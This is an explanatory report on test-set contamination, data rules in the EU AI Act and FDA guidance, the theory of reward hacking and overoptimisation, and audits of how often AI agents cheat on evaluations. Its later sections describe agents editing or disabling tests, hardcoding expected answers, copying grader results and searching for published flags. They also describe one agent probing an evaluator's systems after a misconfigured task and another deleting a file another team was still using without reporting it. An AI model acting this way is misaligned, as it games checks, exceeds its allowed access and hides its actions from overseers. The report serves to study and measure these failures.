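Developers of language models collect text that nobody has divided into training and test sets, so they have to find and remove test items afterwards. Canary strings, the unique markers that benchmark creators put in their test files, are meant to make this easier. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks that all contain the same random identifier, which is too long to appear on any page by chance. Outsiders can also check whether a finished model reproduces the string.

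The marker helps only if developers look for it. As *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out, it does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test. It also fails if someone posts a question on a forum without the marker. BIG-bench carries the marker, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that parts of the benchmark had entered the model's training data by mistake, and OpenAI left it out of the reported results.

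If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, its training data almost certainly contained the string, but the source may have been a page about the benchmark rather than the test itself. Failure to reproduce the string does not rule out leakage, because the model may have trained on copies of the test that lacked it.

Developers therefore also compare the training data with the tests themselves, by matching runs of words or using a language model as a judge, and delete what they find. This routine is called decontamination. Since both methods miss some copies, a bare statement that a developer "decontaminated" its data is worth little. A useful decontamination report gives:

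- the benchmarks and versions that the developer searched for, and whether the search covered post-training and synthetic data
- the matching rule and its threshold
- the number of matches for each benchmark, and what the developer did with them
- scores with and without the test questions that had matches

Developers can measure how much a filter misses by planting known test items in a copy of the training data. If the filter finds all of 100 exact copies but only 60 of 100 paraphrases, it probably lets through about 40% of similar paraphrases. Readers without access to the training data have to trust the developers' report of this result. Developers also cannot filter out a test they have never seen, which becomes a problem if a private test's questions leak.

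### Private tests and when to replace them

The questions in a private test are never published, to prevent contamination. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, uses benchmarks that the company keeps private for this reason. In a strict arrangement, only a few named people can open the test, a log records each access, and developers receive a score but not the questions.

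Private test questions may not stay private. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends the questions to the provider's servers. A contract can forbid the provider to keep them, but the evaluator can do little to check that it complies. A company may also have access to a benchmark used to test its own models. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and the access is not evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement.

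Scores also reveal information about a test. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on 1,000 private questions, and each version's true accuracy is 80%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be too high by an average of 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.4 points. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions. Evaluators can limit it by capping the number of attempts.

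The team should decide in advance what will trigger a new test set, since it may otherwise be tempted to keep one that gives flattering results. Reasonable triggers include:

- questions or answers appearing online
- reaching the maximum number of test runs
- scores so high that the test no longer separates good models
- a change in use, such as a new type of X-ray scanner

To keep new scores comparable with old ones, the evaluators can run several unchanged models on both sets and estimate the difference in difficulty.

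### The case for open tests

The main argument for publishing a test is that outsiders can find its mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a manual check of a widely used multiple-choice exam, estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained errors. The researchers could do this because the exam was public. If a private test had a similar error rate, a lead of two or three points could come from mistakes in the answer key, and no outsider could tell. Publishing the questions also allows critics to judge whether a test measures the skill in its title, and lets other laboratories repeat the result.

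Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by publishing a sample of the questions, letting outside reviewers read the rest in confidence, and releasing everything when they retire the test. If they publish the hash of the test file before its first use, anyone can later confirm that the released questions are the ones used in the test. For ranking commercial models, delayed release seems better than permanent secrecy because outsiders can eventually find errors in the questions, though only after people have relied on the scores.

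### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must have data-governance practices covering where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what they are meant to measure, and any biases or gaps. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

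These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The obligation to publish a summary of training data, which covers general-purpose models such as large language models, has its own dates:

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 10, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
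| Article 10, for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Public training summary, for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Public training summary, for general-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when Article 10 starts to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

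Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly ban overlap between training and test data. The closest provision is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation". A test set full of training examples would hardly be independent, but the Act does not specify how to search for overlap, who may see the test set or when to replace it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include datasheets "where relevant", but providers prepare this documentation for the authorities and need not publish it.

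The amendments also allow providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Other parties may not access these data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These restrictions protect the people concerned but make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat a bias test on the same data.

### Public summaries of training data

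Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they must list large public datasets, describe their use of customer data and synthetic data, and name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If further training adds new data, providers must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

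The summary mainly serves copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, and is too coarse to identify contamination. If it lists a code-hosting site, readers still cannot tell whether the provider downloaded a particular benchmark from that site or later removed the questions. The section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content. Providers may add details of decontamination but are not required to.

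Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. That count predates enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

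### ISO/IEC 5259 and US medical devices

ISO/IEC 5259 is a voluntary international standard, in several parts, on data quality for analytics and machine learning. It covers quality measures such as completeness and balance, and the management processes an organisation needs to maintain them. The EU AI Act presumes legal compliance for companies that follow harmonised European standards, but following ISO/IEC 5259 does not by itself give a company that presumption. Quality measures mostly describe one dataset at a time. Two datasets can each be complete and well balanced and still share half their patients, so an organisation needs a separate check for overlap.

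The most specific treatment of leakage comes from a medical regulator. In January 2025 the FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It warns that leakage between development and validation data makes a device's true performance uncertain, and recommends that manufacturers:

- describe the controls that keep test data away from the development process
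- generally take test data from different clinical sites than the development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example
- prepare test data only in ways that match real use
- keep track of dataset versions

The guidance also asks manufacturers not to use the word "validation" to mean tuning a model. Machine-learning researchers use it that way, but in device regulation it means confirming that a product works for its intended use. A reader who confused the two meanings could mistake a score from tuning for the result of an independent test.

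The FDA's draft recommendations are not binding, and in February 2026 the final version was still on the B-list of the agency's guidance agenda, for lower-priority documents. They also rely heavily on the manufacturer's own account. The draft asks manufacturers who start from a pre-trained model to specify its training data, but a company that builds on a commercial language model may not know what data was used. In that case, a test set from new hospitals is less reassuring, because the manufacturer cannot rule out that the pre-training text included published cases from those hospitals.

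Updates also make a private test set less reliable if each one is tested on the same data. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets manufacturers obtain authorisation in advance for planned changes to a device. A manufacturer that checks every update on the same scans therefore needs to limit the number of test runs too.

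## Why optimising a substitute measure goes wrong

Clean data and a secret test set do not help if training can raise the proxy reward without serving the true objective.

### The CoastRunners boat

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced.

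The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. The training algorithm had worked correctly, because it had found a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earned more points than racing did.

### When a proxy can be hacked

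Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this kind of conflict into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. In CoastRunners, switching from racing to circling earns more points but makes finishing the race less likely.

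Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more points than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because no fixed plan can earn more points than another and be worth less.

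The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it earns 0.5 proxy points on average, and the policy's true value is 0.5. Always cleaning just the kitchen earns 0 proxy points but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. (Their abstract mentions only the trivial case.)

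The proof is simplest when policies can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans. If two non-trivial rewards never conflict, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose that some other policy lies 40% of the way from worst to best under the true reward but 60% of the way under the proxy. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies lies at 50% under both. It scores higher than the other policy on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they place each policy at the same point between worst and best.

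Some restrictions on the set of policies can help. Keeping only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy makes no difference, because that set still contains small continuous variations in every direction. For a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted. If each policy is plotted by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. The guarantee is modest, since the only difference may be that the proxy scores two policies equally when the true reward does not.

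Since nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, the definition cannot separate good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not be hacked. Training may never find the conflicting policy. To predict real failures, researchers also need to know how a proxy goes wrong and how strongly training optimises it.

### Four ways a proxy and its target part company

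Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The mildest is noise, which they call regressional Goodhart. If a proxy equals the true value plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy scores tend to have both high true values and lucky errors. When both parts follow a bell curve with an average of zero,

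expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true value of 3. The expected gain in true value is half the gain in score, but choosing the higher-scoring answer is still right.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers were better in its training data. Training against it then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps.

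In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the target. For example, informative answers are often long, so length is correlated with quality, but padding an answer adds no information. The most direct case is changing the measure itself, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The mechanisms often occur together. For example, a coding agent that edits its own tests breaks the causal link between passing the tests and working software, and does so in response to an incentive that the developers created.

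### Measuring distance from the starting model

To study how harm grows with optimisation, researchers need a measure of how far training has moved a model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model P and a starting model Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x and log is the natural logarithm. If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained model gives the first one 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the trained model favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced.

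The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the parameters alone but changes the distribution of the answers that users see. To calculate by how much, let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that all n draws fall below u is uⁿ, so the winner has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and

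KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

Always picking from the top 1/n of answers would give a divergence of log n. The best of n draws sometimes falls below that group, and the formula's second term corrects for this. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-n changes nothing and the true divergence is zero.

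### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true score as optimisation against a proxy continues. Enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fit the results:

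best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient a controls the early gain and b the later loss. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives:

| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
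| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 2, when n = 147 answers are sampled. Sampling 22,000 answers is no better than sampling six, and at 24 million the entire gain has disappeared. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 147, because the selected answer's proxy score keeps rising as n grows.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed more reliable as optimisation increased. A larger policy model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

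The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more slowly. With the same a and b, it would not peak until d is about 20, although the fitted coefficients differ between methods. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence for a given gain, so the same value of d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

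Of the four mechanisms, Gao and colleagues link noise to the coefficient a, because it makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the true score's eventual fall, and so most of b, to extreme values. They thought their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold model is itself only a proxy for human judges, so the experiment also does not measure any gap between what those judges reward and what they want.

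### What later work confirms and corrects

The same general pattern appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in best-of-n sampling, and removed the fall by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that larger values of n increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Choosing randomly among high-scoring actions instead of always taking the top one helped only modestly.

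Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of n answers lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Since log n is close to the KL divergence, this explains why the true score at first rises in proportion to d. The comparisons used to train the proxy set a second limit, because they contain only so much information about which answers are best. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

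√min(log M, K)

Developers should therefore let the permitted KL divergence grow with log M. Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the peak gain closely (R² = 0.992), log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and growth in proportion to M fitted much worse (0.571). With either of the first two, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

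Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward based on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, assuming that a model that stays close to that point cannot go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this assumption can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

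To see why, suppose a trained model behaves like the starting model except in a share 10/t of cases, where it produces an output with a proxy score of t. This raises the average score by about 10, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence depends on how rare such outputs were at the start:

| Score t | Share of cases | KL, if the chance of a score above t was 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL, if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
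|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | about 0.09 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 0.0002 | about 10 |

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the model can raise its average proxy score without limit with almost no KL divergence, while its true performance stays the same. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true performance, weakening the KL penalty raises true performance without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

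Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A light-tailed reward is evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. Real errors are also probably not independent of quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, prevents unlimited inflation for a broad class of heavy tails.

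Heavy-tailed errors alone do not explain the curves of Gao and colleagues. If the proxy's errors are independent of quality, selecting for a high proxy score can at worst return the true score to its starting level. In their best-of-n formula, the true score eventually falls below that level, which requires errors that are worse for some kinds of output than for others.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

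In coding tasks, the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts dates, and the model can read the five tests that will check it. Most of its programs fail, but a few simply return the five expected answers. A common form of reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight programs. Seven fail, and one returns the stored answers.
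2. The grader runs the tests and gives the shortcut a reward of 1 and the others 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.125. The shortcut is left with +0.875 and each failed program with −0.125.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the shortcut more likely and those of the failed programs less likely.
5. The updated model, which now takes the shortcut more often, writes the next set of programs.

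These steps require the model to produce the shortcut program at least once, but not to understand that it is a shortcut. The model is likely to produce it in a long training run. If the shortcut occurs in one attempt in 1,000, it will probably not appear in eight attempts, but the probability that it appears at least once in 8,000 attempts is more than 99.9%.

The reward does not distinguish a correct program from a shortcut that passes. If training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor until almost all attempts pass, the outcome depends on how common each kind was at the start:

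| Task | Correct at start | Shortcut at start | Correct after training | Shortcut after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Training therefore favours shortcuts mainly on tasks that the model can rarely solve. In a real model, all tasks share the same parameters, so a habit learned on hard tasks can spread to easy ones, and possibly to behaviour outside coding.

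A model can also adapt to a bad test through feedback in a conversation, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context reward hacking. In an example from *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a correct program, which then failed a deliberately wrong test. When shown this result, the model changed the program to satisfy the test, and the new version failed most of the 16 hidden tests. Chen and colleagues found in-context reward hacking in both open and commercial models. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data reduced it but did not eliminate it.

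### Faults in the specification, the grader and the environment

A specification fault occurs when the designers reward the wrong thing. CoastRunners counted the points correctly, but the points did not measure how well the agent raced. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps meant to make learning easier. Here the bonus changed which policy was best. The remedy is to reward something else, such as finishing the course.

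A grader fault occurs when the designers chose the right criterion but the grader applies it wrongly. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. They altered 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged, for instance by adding redundant steps, reordering steps or inserting words such as "clearly". When redundant steps were added, one grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, gave scores more than 10% higher in 47.6% of cases.

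If a grader averages the scores of all steps in a solution, padding raises the result whenever the added steps score above the current average. For example, adding four restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average of a six-step solution from 0.6 to 0.72. The remedy is to repair or replace the grader, because correct reasoning was the right criterion.

An environment fault gives the agent an unintended way to score, such as write access to the test file. Similarly, an agent trained in a simulation may find behaviour that earns a high reward only because the simulation gets the physics wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this problem in the same way as hackability: the simulation and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies usually makes a harmless error in the reward possible, but the paper shows that this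 does not always hold for errors in the simulation. The remedies are to restrict access or correct the simulation.

A single failure can involve more than one fault. If an agent edits its tests, the developers can lock the file, have the grader use a clean copy or penalise the edit. Fixing the access first is usually best, because a penalty works only when the grader detects the edit.

### Is it just a badly set task?

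One objection to the term "reward hacking" is that it blames the machine for a human mistake. This is largely right for CoastRunners, where the designers rewarded the boat for hitting targets and it did so. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports part of the objection. It argues that if a reward was never a reasonable proxy for the goal, a bad result from optimising it is arguably not reward hacking.

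However, the objection depends on the assumption that careful designers could have set the task properly. That would be difficult, because Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is completely safe only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. Gao and colleagues also found that a proxy can be good at one level of optimisation and bad at another. In the worked example, using the reward model improves the answers when developers sample 147, but part of that improvement is lost when they sample 22,000. Even if developers agreed that the task was badly set, they would still need to work out how many answers to sample.

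The objection is also weaker when the instructions are clear. If an agent is told not to alter the tests and alters them anyway, the fault lies in the grader or the environment, not in the request. How often agents do this has to be measured. The term "reward hacking" describes a gap between the proxy and the true objective, and it applies whether the designer, the grader or the model is at fault.

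## How often AI agents cheat on their tasks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the records of its past evaluations for the two kinds of cheating that Hamin and Edelman distinguish. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer, and in grader gaming, it exploits the scoring. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect even a model whose training data contained none of the questions.

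CAISI reported successful cheating on three benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix real bugs in open-source software. In CVE-Bench, the agent must attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. CAISI uses an internal version with some private tasks.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of logs, at least |
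|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published flags or solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code for the tests alone | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Disabled the server without using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

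These percentages come from very few cases. CAISI ran 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once per model and names five models, so there were about 2,490 logs. Two of these contained a successful code lookup, both by OpenAI's o3, and five contained a solution that suited only the tests, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. The pooled rate of 0.2% for such solutions therefore combines 1% for o4-mini with zero for the other four models.

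The CVE-Bench figure depends heavily on the tasks, because there were only 15 and several models found the same loopholes in some of them. In one task, the agent was supposed to trap the server in an endless loop with a specially built request, but GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. A few fixes to the benchmark could remove most of this cheating without any change to the models.

### Using models to review transcripts

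CAISI had too many transcripts (full records of what an agent wrote and did) for people to read them all, so it used language models to review them, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the original grader's score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that lists known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count. Each reviewer names any rubric category that applies, points to the relevant messages and gives its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

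People then confirmed every successful cheat in the table. That removes false alarms but cannot recover the cheats that the reviewers missed, so the published rates are lower bounds. For example, if one reviewer is almost certain and gives a score of 9, while the others give 3 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the case doesn't count.

They also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files eight times, but the scoring system restores those files before grading.

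Some independent evidence suggests that language models can detect cheating by agents. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. They compared a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files with the verdicts of human reviewers. The judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Unclear cases are harder because people may also disagree about whether a solution is a legitimate shortcut.

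### Three cheating rates for one benchmark

Two later audits of Cybench gave much higher figures than CAISI's 0.3%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an audit called Meerkat found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own study, for the security company Dreadnode, found it in 37.1%.

The Dreadnode study ran 22 models on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty, once under each of three sets of instructions. With neutral instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of the 506 runs, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. About 210 runs passed, and 78 of those involved cheating. The cheating rate is therefore 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all runs, which is the denominator CAISI uses.

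The remaining gap is about fiftyfold, and several differences could contribute to it. Dreadnode's models were newer, and its agents had a web search tool, whereas those in CAISI's examples reached the web through general coding tools. Kouremetis also counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, while CAISI counted only cheating that led directly to the solution. If an agent searched for a published answer, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself, Kouremetis would count the pass as cheated but CAISI would not.

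The neutral instructions did not forbid online searches. When the instructions banned them under threat of automatic failure, the share of runs in which agents tried to cheat, successfully or not, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one run by cheating, and the agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own files. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so a small increase could easily be due to chance.

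### Tasks with no honest solution

Audits like these depend on someone recognising a cheat. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic avoided this problem in ImpossibleBench (2025), which changes existing coding tasks so that models can pass the tests only by cheating. CAISI's *Background* reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

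The result shows what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, not how often they cheat on ordinary work. The design puts unusual pressure on an honest agent, which can only fail the test or report that the task is impossible.

Such pressure also arises by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes a hacking task that had no solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model under test tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

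### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take a shortcut when they could also do the task honestly. Each task has six steps and involves building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing records from several files. The instructions ask the agent to complete the task and do not mention cheating or monitoring.

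A program outside the agent's workspace recomputes the correct answer, and fixed rules search the log for six kinds of exploit, such as copying leaked answers or altering the evaluation. Because these checks are separate, a run can produce the correct answer and still be flagged for cheating. In one case, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file. It noticed a folder that held the grader's results and copied the answer in two steps instead of about eight. When Thaman removed access to the folder, o3 did the work properly.

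Thaman tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts. These are nine of them:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
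| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair to compare because they share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. However, the models' entire post-training differs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

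The exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked several tasks into a chain, with a sharp increase at a length of five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. The agent can correct its work on the earlier steps until it looks right, but then it has to submit something that may fail.

Thaman changed the environment to limit file access, verify each step and protect the evaluation files, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could mostly do the work without the exploits.

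The smallest figures need some caution. The reported intervals correspond to about 275 observations per model, or fewer than 70 for each of the four kinds of task. One exploit in 70 observations would give a rate of 1.4%, but the paper lists DeepSeek-V3 at 0.4% to 0.8% on each kind, so these rates cannot be simple proportions of a sample that small.

The rules may also miss exploits. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain them. Because the rules leave most runs unflagged, that could nearly double the average exploit rate of 6.5%.

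### Gray Swan's tracker

The broadest comparison of current models is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covered 20 models on its reward-hacking benchmark in early December 2026. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

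| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behaviour that isn't an attempt to fool a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Someone choosing a model for office work may care more about this than about edited test files, but CAISI measured a different behaviour.

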